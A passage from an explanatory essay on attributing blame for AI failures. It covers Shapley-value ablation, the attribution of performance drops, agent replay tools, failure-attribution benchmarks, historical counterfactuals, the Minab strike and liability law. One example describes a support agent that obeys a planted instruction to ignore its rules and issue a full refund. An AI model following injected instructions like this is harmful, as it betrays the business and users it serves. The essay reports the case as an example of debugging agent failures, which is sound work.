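| C, M, D | 9 | 28 | 1 |
| **Average** | **4.3** | **20.7** | **13.0** |

Putting the model first in the order reduces its share from 14.7 points to 4.3 and raises the data's share from 11.2 to 20.7, even though an investigator might choose that order to give the root cause proper credit.

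Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues explain why in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023). Each order credits the later of two factors with any effect they produce only in combination. If either factor alone would be enough, the earlier one gets the credit, as intended. If both are necessary, the earlier one gets nothing. Putting the data first therefore gives the data 0 points and the context 38 in the small clinic with joint necessity, but gives the data 38 and the context 0 in the one with overdetermination.

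Kelen and colleagues also found the problem in real data when they used census and police figures to predict violent crime in American communities. The proportion of people aged 12 to 29 explained 7.58% of the variation on its own, and the proportion of men who had never married explained 9.22%. Together they explained 22.70%, more than the sum of the two, even though they are strongly correlated and would be expected to overlap. Whichever variable was added second therefore got almost twice the credit it would get alone.

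They conclude that asymmetric values aren't always reliable for root-cause analysis, and recommend using them with models in which the effects simply add. This worked fairly well on a large set of mobile-network data, where interactions between groups of variables accounted for only about 5% of what the full model explained. It wouldn't work for the clinic, because the additive model that best fits the eight failure rates predicts 26.5% for the failing system and −6.5% for the old one.

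Changing the order also isn't enough to credit the model for the data it produced. The table above keeps the old data in place when the new model arrives, even though we supposed that the model brings its data with it. If the data changes with the model, only two independent changes remain, the model with its data and the context. The model and its data add 8 points if they come before the context and 37 if they come after, for an average of 22.5, and the context gets 15.5. So the model's share is 14.7 points if we ignore where the data came from, 4.3 if we use only the order, and 22.5 if we count the data as part of the model's effect.

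In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) argue for following the causal order when explaining changes in Amazon's sales figures. They criticise the graph-based Shapley method, which two of them helped to develop. To see how the two approaches differ, suppose a shop sells 100 units at £10. It raises the price to £12, at which its customers would normally buy 90, but they buy only 80. Revenue falls from £1,000 to £960.

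Zhou and colleagues would change the price first and let customers respond as they used to, which gives revenue of 90 × £12 = £1,080. The price rise added £80, and the customers' new behaviour took away 10 × £12 = £120. A Shapley value averages this result with the one from the opposite order, in which customers change their habits while the price is still £10. If they would then have bought 90 units, their behaviour cost £100 in that order, and the average is £110.

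They call the opposite order causally infeasible and show in simulations that their method comes closer to the true contributions when both price and behaviour change. But they define the true contributions by the causal order, so the simulations can't show whether that order is right. Although prices affect sales, customers can easily lose interest in a product before its price goes up. Similarly, the clinic's model helped to write the data, but an engineer can still install the new data without the new model, and has already tested that combination.

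### Dividing a drop in a model's performance

Researchers also use Shapley values when nobody has changed the model but its performance drops because the data it receives has changed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, developed an influential version of this. Suppose a model that predicts deaths in intensive care does worse in a new region. The patients may be older, their vital signs may vary with age in a different way, or the same signs may carry a different risk. Zhang and colleagues treat each of these relationships as a player:

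1. Draw a causal graph that shows which variables affect which others. It determines the list of relationships that could have changed.
2. For every combination of relationships, estimate how well the model would do if only those had changed. No such patients exist, so the method gives more weight to patients from the old region who resemble the new region's patients in the relevant respect.
3. Average each relationship's added effect over all the orders.

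The method assumes that the graph is correct and includes every relevant variable, that the relationships can change independently, and that the old data covers every kind of patient found in the new region. If the graph is wrong, the method can blame the wrong variable. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model predicts Y from X. The drop in performance is the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X, but it should be attributed to a different variable in each case. It is generally impossible to tell from data alone which graph is right.

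To create a known cause, they removed some older patients from a set of intensive-care data from the American Midwest. They then trained a model on the remaining patients and tested it on 250 patients from the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to the difference in age. When they added older patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

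This is good evidence that the method can find a cause worth fixing. It doesn't confirm the 29.5%, because retraining can also change how the model handles everything else, so the gain from a repair needn't equal the cause's share of the past drop.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied the approach to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They had 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. When they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's, they attributed an average of 7.4% to annotation and 1.6% to the scans. When they tested on a different centre, they attributed an average of 6.5% to the scans and 2.6% to annotation. The ranking is plausible, but the spread was larger than the average in every case (7.4% ± 8.9%,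 for example). Gordaliza and colleagues also suspect that some annotators had labelled different sets of cases, which would mix the two causes.

Forcing the shares to sum to the total can hide what a method has failed to explain. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the unexplained part its own share. The method explains a change in a model's average prediction by changes in the proportions of different groups in the data. For example, a bank's model might approve more loans because the mix of applicants has changed. In one test, a model of 100 decision trees predicted a rate of cancer 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for earlier ones. Each tree provided its own list of groups, and the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%. Bewley and colleagues use the tree that leaves the least unexplained. This makes the explanation more complete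 but not necessarily more causal, since another tree might explain nearly as much with different groups.

The data can also change because the software that prepares it breaks. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) includes computing steps among the possible causes, such as a failed job that fills a column with blanks, and suggests using Shapley values to divide the shift among the causes.

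*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much performance would improve if engineers repaired one fault and left everything else as it is now, instead of dividing the drop. In the clinic example, this is the single removal from the failing system, and it is the right quantity for deciding what to repair.

The main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people have lost interest, or because a fault has replaced some users' listening data with zeros. The data can look the same in both cases, but only the people who have lost interest are more likely to leave. When users really had changed, a standard method that assumes such a change estimated the model's score to within 0.01. When the cause was a software fault, the method was off by 0.16, compared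 with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed. Separating the two causes generally improved the estimates, but the researchers had introduced the faults in these tests themselves and usually assumed that engineers had already identified them.

### When a share is worth reporting

People who defend Shapley values can accept most of these criticisms. The values were designed to divide a total among factors, so they can do that job well even if they can't predict the result of a repair. Their advantage over a single sequence of removals is that nobody can shift the blame by choosing which factor to restore first. If the parties have no agreed reason to treat one factor differently, splitting the shared points equally is a sensible default.

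The clinic's engineers could report that the model's share was "14.7 of 38 points, with three factors, the old versions as baselines, and shared effects split equally". They should include the factors, baselines and splitting rule because changing any of them could change the share. They should also report the 34-point drop from restoring the old model, because anyone planning a repair will need that figure.

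The suppliers would do best to agree on the rule, the factors and the baselines before anyone runs the tests, because once the results are in, each supplier can find an ordering of the factors that makes its own share tiny.

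## Explain one particular failure, with or without a rerun

A finding such as "the model's share was 14.7 of 38 points" describes a large number of answers. It doesn't explain why the assistant gave one nurse the adult dose of a medicine when the patient was a child, although on another day it might have asked the patient's age. To explain that answer, the clinic's engineers have to find out what caused it in that run.

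An assistant like this often works as an *agent*, meaning that the model takes several steps, calling tools and reading the results, before it replies. Suppose the log shows four steps:

1. The assistant opened the patient's record, which gave no age.
2. It decided to answer without asking for the age.
3. It looked up the adult dose.
4. It wrote the reply.

People reading this log could reasonably blame the record, the decision or the reply. *Replay* lets the engineers test these explanations. They restore the run to just before one step, either change something or let the model choose again, and then let the agent finish.

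### The last step at which the run could be saved

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software for explaining a particular failure. In its main example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

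At any step, the software can resample the model's choice, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit what the agent has read so far, or swap in another model for the rest of the run. An engineer can therefore ablate the context or the model within a single run. The engineer can't change the training data mid-run, but could swap in a model fine-tuned on different data.

Redrawing is the basic test. The engineers keep the earlier steps as they were, let the same model choose again, and count how often the run still fails. They have to repeat this many times because a language model's choices are partly random. With 200 reruns from each step, the clinic might get these results:

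| Step redrawn | Runs that still fail, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 1. open the record | 96 |
| 2. decide to answer without asking the age | 104 |
| 3. look up the adult dose | 200 |
| 4. write the reply | 200 |

Redrawing step 1 prevents slightly more failures than redrawing step 2, but the gap between 96 and 104 is well within chance. Opening the record in step 1 wasn't the mistake. Restarting there helps only because the model then has to make the decision in step 2 again. Any harmless early step can look important for the same reason.

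Shah's solution is to look for the *point of commitment*, the latest step where redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. For the clinic this is step 2, because all 200 reruns from step 3 failed.

The last step at which a run could be saved isn't always the step that went wrong. Suppose that in one rerun out of 100, the assistant notices at step 3 that the dosing table has a separate column for children. With 200 reruns, the engineers would see about two rescues, which the software would probably treat as no effect. With 2,000, they would see about 20, and the point of commitment would move to step 3 even though the assistant hadn't changed. Engineers should therefore report the effect of every step, as well as which step the rule selects.

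### When two steps have to go wrong

Redrawing one step at a time has the same weakness as removing one factor at a time. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and count the failure as 1. If the engineers test each step by redrawing it while keeping the mistake in the other, the failure usually disappears, so each step seems fully responsible and the two effects sum to about 2. If they instead redraw the other step in every comparison, the run usually succeeds whether or not they keep the mistake they are testing, so each step seems irrelevant and the effects sum to about 0.

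Shah tested this on an artificial three-step run in which two of the steps had to go wrong. The total effect to be divided was 1 − q² = 0.91, where q is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, so q was 0.3. The other probabilities follow:

| Mistakes kept | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| one | 0.3 |
| both | 1 |

If the other mistake stays in place, each step has an effect of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the two effects sum to 1.4. If the other step is redrawn, each has an effect of 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and they sum to 0.42. Neither sum is 0.91. (The sums approach 2 and 0 when a second attempt almost never repeats the mistake.)

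Each step's Shapley value is the average of its two effects, (0.7 + 0.21)/2, or 0.455. Shah's software used repeated runs to estimate values of 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and close to 0 for the third. The estimates are accurate, but an engineer couldn't tell from them, or from any Shapley values, that correcting either step would have been enough.

Shah checked these results only on artificial models with known answers, so the checks don't show how well the method works on real agents. The demonstrations also use imitation tools. A clinic would need them too, because rerunning an agent 200 times with real tools to explain one prescription could issue 200 more.

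### Replacing a step with a better one

Instead of letting the same model try again, we can give it a corrected step. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write three corrected versions of each step, based on feedback about how the run failed. A step's *Causal Responsibility Score* is 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

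Several steps can score 1, so the scores aren't shares. Like single removals, they also miss overdetermined failures, in which every step scores 0.

The score also depends on how good the corrections are. A capable model could write the child's dose directly into the clinic assistant's reply. Step 4 would then score 1, although the mistake came earlier. Bonagiri and colleagues choose the smallest edit that works, but this doesn't rule out such a correction. A score of 1 is good evidence that changing the step could have saved the run, but weaker evidence that the run went wrong there.

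Their method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. But they reran the corrected version only for programming tasks. For mathematics, web research and medical browsing, they used a model to predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded. These predicted successes account for 354 of the 555 repairs.

### Checking that the replay matches the original

A replay is useful only if the restored run behaves like the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in an environment where tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of the language model. They saved the run at 24 states, restored each snapshot, and compared what happened next with the original run.

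The restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones, byte for byte, but the continuation still differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. A program draws random numbers from a fixed sequence, and the snapshot hadn't recorded the original run's position in that sequence, so different tool calls failed after the restart. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position as well, all 24 states matched at both failure rates.

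All five copies of each snapshot restarted from the same wrong place in the sequence, so they agreed with one another in all 24 states, and comparing them wouldn't have revealed the problem. Checking only the final grade would have missed it too, because the script kept retrying until its tools worked and the grade never changed. Nobody has yet measured whether small differences like these change what a language model does.

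Engineers who rent a model from another company may not be able to replay a run exactly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one such model identical requests with the same random seed, none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched, though this is a very small sample. Shah's method still works without exact replay, because it only requires the restored runs to fail about as often as the original would have. But engineers do need an exact replay to claim that this particular run would have succeeded.

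Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring the run without any edits, measuring how closely it matches the original, and publishing the result. No one had done this for any of the replay methods they reviewed. They also warn about editing an agent's history after a mistake has changed the world. If the clinic's assistant wrote the adult dose on the patient's chart at step 3, deleting the mistake from the conversation leaves it on the chart. The engineers then have to decide whether to correct the chart too, just as they have to decide whether to keep or regenerate data that a removed factor had affected.

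### Asking a language model to read the log

Replays cost money and need a working copy of every tool, so developers often give the log to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. Researchers usually define that step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. In 2025, the best method found it only 14.2% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs, according to Bonagiri and colleagues.

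A much larger successor, *Who&When Pro* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, its developers exactly replayed the beginning of a successful run, planted one error, and let the agent continue. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on both benchmarks, along with a method of their own that they trained to find the decisive step:

| Decisive step found (%) | Who&When Pro, text runs | Who&When, automatically built agent teams | Who&When, hand-built agent teams |
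|---|---|---|---|
| random guess | 25.7 | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 63.6 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| ReCast | 91.4 | 45.4 | 33.3 |

Language models have clearly improved since 2025, but they do far better when someone has planted the error. ReCast also had an advantage on Who&When Pro because it had trained on other runs from the same benchmark.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that planted errors can be recognised without understanding the run. In the two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning, a word-counting classifier found 95% and 100% of the errors, even though it read one step at a time and couldn't have noticed a step contradicting an earlier one. In one of those systems, ALFAgent, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, gave the right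 answer 99.7% of the time.

Models trained on ALFAgent's labels learned to depend on this. They scored between 99.7% and 100%, but when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, their scores fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. A developer who chose a tool by its benchmark score would have picked the trained models, which might do badly on real failures.

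Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made by themselves. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time both scored 50.3% overall, but they succeeded on different cases:

| Correct (%) | Planted errors | Agents' own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| one-turn classifier | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 |

Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because every coding failure in the test was planted. Still, the tie depends on the benchmark's mix of cases, and the clinic would care mostly about the right-hand column.

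### Can one planted error test entangled causes?

The advantage of planting an error is that the benchmark's developers know what they changed, whereas human annotators usually have to guess what caused a failure. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators looked for the earliest step that directly caused each failure, but they didn't have to correct that step and rerun the agent to check.

Each run has only one planted cause, so a benchmark built this way can't show whether a method recognises two mistakes that were both necessary for a failure, or two that were each enough to cause it. Even a single planted error may not cause a failure on its own. If the agent would normally have caught the error two steps later, the failure also depended on the missed check, but the benchmark gives no credit to a judge that names that check.

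In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two agreed on 27.8%, and just one expert marked the remaining 56.1%.

According to In and colleagues, such failures often have several reasonable explanations. In one of their examples, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another is fine with them writing code first. The analysts have different baselines for the correct run, so they are answering different contrastive questions. This differs from finding two causes that interact. Some disagreements may also be mistakes, and nobody can tell which ones without reruns.

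They also argue that language models are better at this task than older benchmarks suggested. They asked each model three times and ranked the steps by how often it named them, then compared that ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built systems, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. Combining models from different companies helped a little. These results show that models can produce a useful list of suspect steps, but the experts may be wrong, so agreement with them is limited evidence about causes.

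A better test would plant combinations of causes. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) did this in a simulation of payment systems, where the causes included faults outside the agent.

### The agent or its surroundings

In one of Sharma's cases, a customer pays $24.99 for an order, but the message confirming the payment never reaches the payment processor. Messages also arrive at the bank feed in the wrong order. The agent keeps checking, sees no payment and refers the case to someone else, and the merchant loses $28. Repairing either fault would have prevented the loss, so each fault has a Shapley value of $14.

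An investigator who tests only the agent's actions instead attributes the merchant's whole $28 loss to the decision not to ship, because shipping the goods at the start would have prevented it. But at that point the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid.

Sharma planted known causes in 545 simulated cases. In 365 of them, the cause was one or more faulty messages, and the agent-only analysis blamed the agent every time. Sharma acknowledges that this was inevitable, because the analysis could not name any other cause. The analysis is Sharma's simplified version of existing methods, and it is a little unfair to Shah's software, which can replace a tool's result. An investigator could use that feature to test whether a missing message caused the failure, but would first have to suspect that a message was missing.

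Among methods that can repair messages, the planted combinations show clear differences:

| Method | One faulty message (% found) | Two, both necessary (% found) | Two, either enough (% found) | Reruns per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repair one message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 8.4 |
| find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Shapley values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 280.1 |

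Finding the smallest set of repairs is the best choice for someone who only wants to fix the problem. It takes few reruns, and it works even when either of two faults alone would cause the loss. But Sharma tested it on fixed programs, where every rerun gave a definite answer, and a language model would need many more reruns.

Sharma also divides each loss between the faulty messages and the agent's decisions. Sharma first repairs all the messages and measures how far the loss falls, then replaces the agent's program with the best available one and measures how much further it falls. Sharma calls this split exact, and the two parts always sum to the total, but their sizes may still depend on which step comes first. When the clinic's engineers restored their factors in sequence, the drops also summed to the total, but the size of each drop depended on the order.

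Sharma's own averages show how much the order matters here. One rule-based program lost an average of $213.63 per case. The best available program lost $31.37, and message faults made no difference to its average loss. We can therefore work out what happens if we replace the program first:

| What changes first | Due to the messages | Due to the program | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the messages (Sharma's order) | $160 | $22 | $31 |
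| the program | $0 | $182 | $31 |

Most of the loss occurred only because the messages were unreliable and the program couldn't cope with them. Sharma's order attributes this joint loss to the messages, while the reverse order attributes it to the program.

Some benchmarks avoid this problem by leaving such cases out. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes every run that failed only because of an infrastructure timeout. Its annotators considered those causes too obvious to be a useful test, but without these runs, a method that always blames the agent can score well.

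Failures can also come from a badly designed task. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that sorts failed software runs by whether the agent made a mistake or the task was defective. When the model doing the sorting could run code, its best agreement with human annotators was 0.833, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.929. Weaker models tended to misclassify agent mistakes as task defects.

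### When the agent made its own surroundings

Sometimes an agent's surroundings are the result of its own earlier work. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models 100 series of related software bugs, 304 bugs in all. In one condition, the agent started each bug with code that contained the correct fixes for all the earlier bugs in the series. In the other, it had to continue from the code it had left behind.

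The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they inherited their own. The later bugs weren't harder in themselves, as GPT-5.5's results show:

| Bugs fixed by GPT-5.5 (%) | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting from correct code | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| starting from its own code | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |

In one set of experiments, agents working from their own code failed on 663 second and third bugs. When they started from the correct code instead, they succeeded on 318 of these (48%). This directly tests the effect of the starting code, because the model and the bug stay the same. The test is less reliable for any single bug, because some of the failures would have disappeared on a second attempt from the agents' own code.

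An investigator who looks only at the third bug would attribute such a failure to the code the agent inherited, while one who looks at the whole series would attribute it to the agent, which wrote that code. Both are right about the period they examined. When Jin, Tung and colleagues could trace the problem to one file, the agent had changed too little in an earlier fix about nine times as often as it had changed too much. Sometimes the incomplete fix wasn't the agent's mistake, because a few tests require features that the earlier bug reports never mentioned.

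Restarting from correct code shows only that something about the inherited code mattered. An engineer would have to correct the earlier fixes separately and together, as with the clinic's factors, to find out which one was responsible.

### Failures nobody can rerun

Investigators can't rerun a war or a patient's death. Historians always have this problem, and in 1905 the German sociologist Max Weber described how they deal with it. The historian imagines one part of the past changed, and asks whether the same outcome "would be expected". To answer, the historian relies on what Weber called rules of experience, rough generalisations about how people and events usually behave. This is the same comparison as in an ablation, except that the historian judges what the second run would have produced instead of running it.

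In *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, the philosopher Julian Reiss examined how historians use this method. They accept an imagined change only if it is specific enough to judge and could plausibly have happened given what else we know about the time.

One of his examples is the claim that Britain could have prevented the Second World War, or at least made it no worse, by confronting Hitler at Munich in 1938. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed in appeasement and had silenced his critics in the cabinet, so the historian Yuen Foong Khong asked whether somebody else could have been prime minister, rather than simply imagining a firmer Chamberlain. Khong found three plausible candidates who would have taken a harder line, including Winston Churchill.

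Most philosophers would object to this step because, like David Lewis, they keep everything before the imagined change the same. If we also change the event's causes, those causes may produce the difference in outcome. With Churchill as prime minister, Britain might also have rearmed faster, so a better outcome wouldn't show that firmness at Munich caused it.

Reiss concludes that historians who work this way find *difference-makers* rather than causes in the philosophers' sense. He argues that making a difference is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a cause. The two rocks that break a window together illustrate why it isn't necessary, and a barometer illustrates why it isn't sufficient. Had the barometer reading dropped, there would probably have been a storm, but only because we imagine the air pressure dropping too. Reiss doesn't want historians to stop working this way, because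 he thinks difference-makers suit their purposes better than causes do.

Someone who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know what change would make a difference and how anyone could bring it about. But if the imagined change brings others with it, the investigator should report the effect of all of them together. For example, someone who imagines a different government and concludes that "a firmer policy would have prevented the war" has named only part of what they changed.

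*On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2024) defends what-if questions with a theory of explanation based on interventions. On this view, explaining an event means saying what it depended on, so historians who give causal explanations already rely on claims about what would have happened otherwise. This is a strong reply to Carr, who called such questions a parlour game, and to the historian Richard Evans, who complained that they often rest on thin evidence.

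Virmajoki also thinks philosophers have worried too much about how to imagine the change and too little about how to work out its consequences. One of his examples is Arthur Eddington, the British astronomer whose observations during the 1919 eclipse confirmed Einstein's prediction about the bending of light. Eddington was a Quaker who wanted to reconcile British and German scientists after the First World War. Without his faith he might have had no reason to test a German physicist's theory, but it is hard to know whether someone else would have made the observations that year.

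Long chains of events make this harder. Reiss discusses the historian Victor Davis Hanson's claim that Western civilisation depended on the Greek naval victory over Persia at Salamis in 480 BC. The argument has three links: without Themistocles' plan the Greeks would have lost the battle, without the battle they would have lost the war, and without winning the war their culture would not have survived in recognisable form. If each link had an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only a 51% chance.

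Replay largely solves Virmajoki's problem, because the engineers can watch what happens after a change instead of working it out. It helps less with the other problem, because somebody still has to decide exactly what to change and whether the changed system could have existed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war with Iran. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

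Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported in June (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

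Nobody can rerun the strike, but Weber's method turns each of the reported causes into a question that evidence could help to answer:

| Reported cause | Imagined change | What investigators would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| outdated intelligence | planners had current information about the site | whether they would have removed it from the target list |
| ignored warnings | somebody acted on the warnings | whether the warnings applied to this site and came early enough |
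| over-reliance on AI | people checked the targets more thoroughly | whether the information they had would have revealed the mistake |

The third change, less reliance on AI, is the least specific. It could mean more people checking each target, fewer targets per day, or a campaign without Maven. Each of these baselines could give a different answer. For example, more checkers might have made no difference if they had only the same outdated intelligence.

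The reported causes could easily be entangled. Suppose the strike happened only because the information was old and no one checked it properly. Then either current information or a proper check would have saved the children. Evidence of either outdated intelligence or careless use of AI therefore wouldn't show that the other was harmless.

Palantir's statement and the press reports could both be true, because software can work exactly as its makers intended and still affect the outcome, for example by producing targets faster than people can check them. Maven may have mattered simply because a campaign without it would have been planned more slowly and might never have reached this target. But a campaign without Maven would also differ in its pace, its staff's work and perhaps its whole target list. The comparison would therefore show that a method of fighting made a difference, without showing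 that the software misidentified a school.

Investigators with access to the records may be able to replay part of what happened. If the military kept the data and the versions of the software it used, engineers could run the targeting system once with the old information and once with current information. If Claude was involved, they could repeat both tests with a different model in its place. Comparing the four results would show whether the choice of model changed what the software proposed, and whether it did so only when the information was old. Investigators can't rerun the decisions of the people who received the warnings and approved the targets, so they would have to ask what those people knew that day, how much time they had, and what they had done about similar warnings before.

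## Say who must answer for the failure, and write the finding

The clinic's engineers know that restoring the old model would cut the failure rate by 34 points, more than any other single change, but this doesn't establish that the model's developer should pay for the harm. A company can make a large difference to a failure without doing anything wrong, and the tests may not have covered the role of the person who had the best chance of preventing it.

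### Duty, foresight and control

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers describes two conditions philosophers commonly set for holding someone morally responsible for an outcome. The person's action must have caused the outcome, and the person must have been aware, in some form, of the action's possible moral consequences. It usually also matters whether the person had a duty to act differently and enough control to do so. Courts ask similar questions when deciding whether someone was negligent.

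Suppose an inquiry into the clinic's update finds that:

- The model's developer had warned customers that the new model often answers without asking for missing details.
- The firm that supplied the fine-tuning data kept to its contract and never saw the clinic's records.
- The firm that wrote the instructions had promised to test them on records with no patient age, but didn't.
- The clinic's manager read the developer's warning and released the update anyway.

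These facts don't change any of the eight failure rates, but they matter a lot for blame. The developer supplied the factor that made the largest difference but has a good defence. The manager isn't in the table, because nobody tested the assistant under a different manager, but he had the power to stop the release.

The easiest factor to fix may not be the one at fault. The context is the quickest to restore, but the fault might be careless selection of the training data. Some legal economists would make whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply pay for it, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. This may be good policy, but it bases payment on the cost of prevention rather than on who did wrong. The party that can repair a system most cheaply after it fails may also differ from the one that could have prevented the failure most cheaply.

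### Should liability follow causal contribution?

If several parties did wrong, someone has to decide how much each should pay. Under tort law, which makes people compensate others for wrongful harm, a defendant is either fully liable for a loss or not liable at all. In *Partial Liability* (2017), Alex Kaiserman argues that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss.

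One of Kaiserman's examples is a car crash caused by a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm. Suppose the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rainstorm. The drunkenness then contributes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and the rainstorm about 0.18. The driver would owe roughly 82% of the loss, and the victim would bear the rest because nobody is liable for the rainstorm.

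Kaiserman defends the theory on grounds of corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the losses they cause. On this view, a drunk driver shouldn't have to pay for the part of a loss that bad weather caused.

The closest equivalents in the clinic are the failure rates when only one factor is new, which are 4% for the model and 3% each for the data and the context. The same calculation gives contributions of 40%, 30% and 30%. But it ignores the rates for combinations, so it would give the same answer if the full update failed 6% of the time instead of 40%. Each rate also includes the old system's 2% failure rate. Subtracting that from each changes the contributions to 50%, 25% and 25%.

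The theory can also be hard on the patient. If only the firm that wrote the instructions did wrong, it would owe 30% of the loss and the injured patient would bear 70%, even though restoring the old context would have prevented three quarters of the failures.

Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* considers a similar principle, that people are morally responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they contributed to causing it. She shows that this principle can give opposite answers. Two assassins, unaware of each other, each shoot the same victim. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, he is unusually hardy, and it takes both bullets to kill him.

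If causing a death means producing it, each assassin seems more responsible in the first version, because each bullet was enough on its own to kill the victim. If it means that the death depended on the shot, each seems more responsible in the second, because either assassin could have saved the victim by not firing. Bernstein doesn't choose between these two ideas of causation and finds no principled rule for doing so.

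The two small clinics have the same structure as the two shootings. Suppose one firm sold identical data to both. If we judge responsibility by production, the firm is more responsible in the clinic where either the data or the context alone was enough to cause the failure. If we judge it by dependence, as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does, the firm is more responsible in the clinic where the failure needed both.

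On the dependence view, a careless supplier becomes less responsible simply because another supplier was careless too, which seems far too lenient. But the view has some support. Bernstein imagines 100 assassins who each press a button that would be enough to kill the victim, and notes that many people think each assassin is less responsible because there are so many of them.

Whichever view we take, the data firm's responsibility depends partly on luck. The firm treated both clinics identically and both fail 40% of the time, but it couldn't know what else each clinic would change. Bernstein uses the term *proportionality luck* for cases where circumstances outside people's control affect how large a part they play in an outcome.

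She also argues that no leading theory of causation measures the kind of contribution that matters morally. In one example, a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician gets into the control system and launches it. The scientist transfers far more energy to the weapon, but the politician is more responsible for the launch. Measuring contributions to an AI system by computing effort would give similarly odd results, because training the base model takes vastly more computing than writing the instructions.

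Her example of unpaid debts is closer to the clinic's problem with removing one cause at a time. Joe needs $800 for rent. Two friends owe him $300 each and two owe him $500 each. None of them pays, and he loses his home. Bernstein thinks the friends who owed $500 are more responsible. But no single repayment would have covered the rent, so if we changed one friend's behaviour at a time, we would conclude that none of them made a difference.

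*Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) argues against philosophers who deny that causation has degrees. Even if it does have degrees, the clinic would still have to choose how to measure them.

### Harm that nobody can divide

Courts can often avoid dividing the harm, at least at first. Under *joint and several liability*, an injured person can claim the whole loss from any one of the parties liable for it. That party can then try to recover some of the money from the others.

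Suppose a court awards a patient €100,000 against the clinic's three suppliers, and the data firm has gone bankrupt. If each supplier owed only the share calculated above (40%, 30% and 30%), the patient would receive €70,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full €100,000 from the model's developer. The developer may recover part of it from the firm that wrote the instructions, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that.

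The obvious complaint is that a rich company with a small part in the failure may end up paying everyone's share. This seems more acceptable when the companies chose to do business together, since they could have checked one another's work or bought insurance, choices the patient did not have.

### The EU's product liability rules

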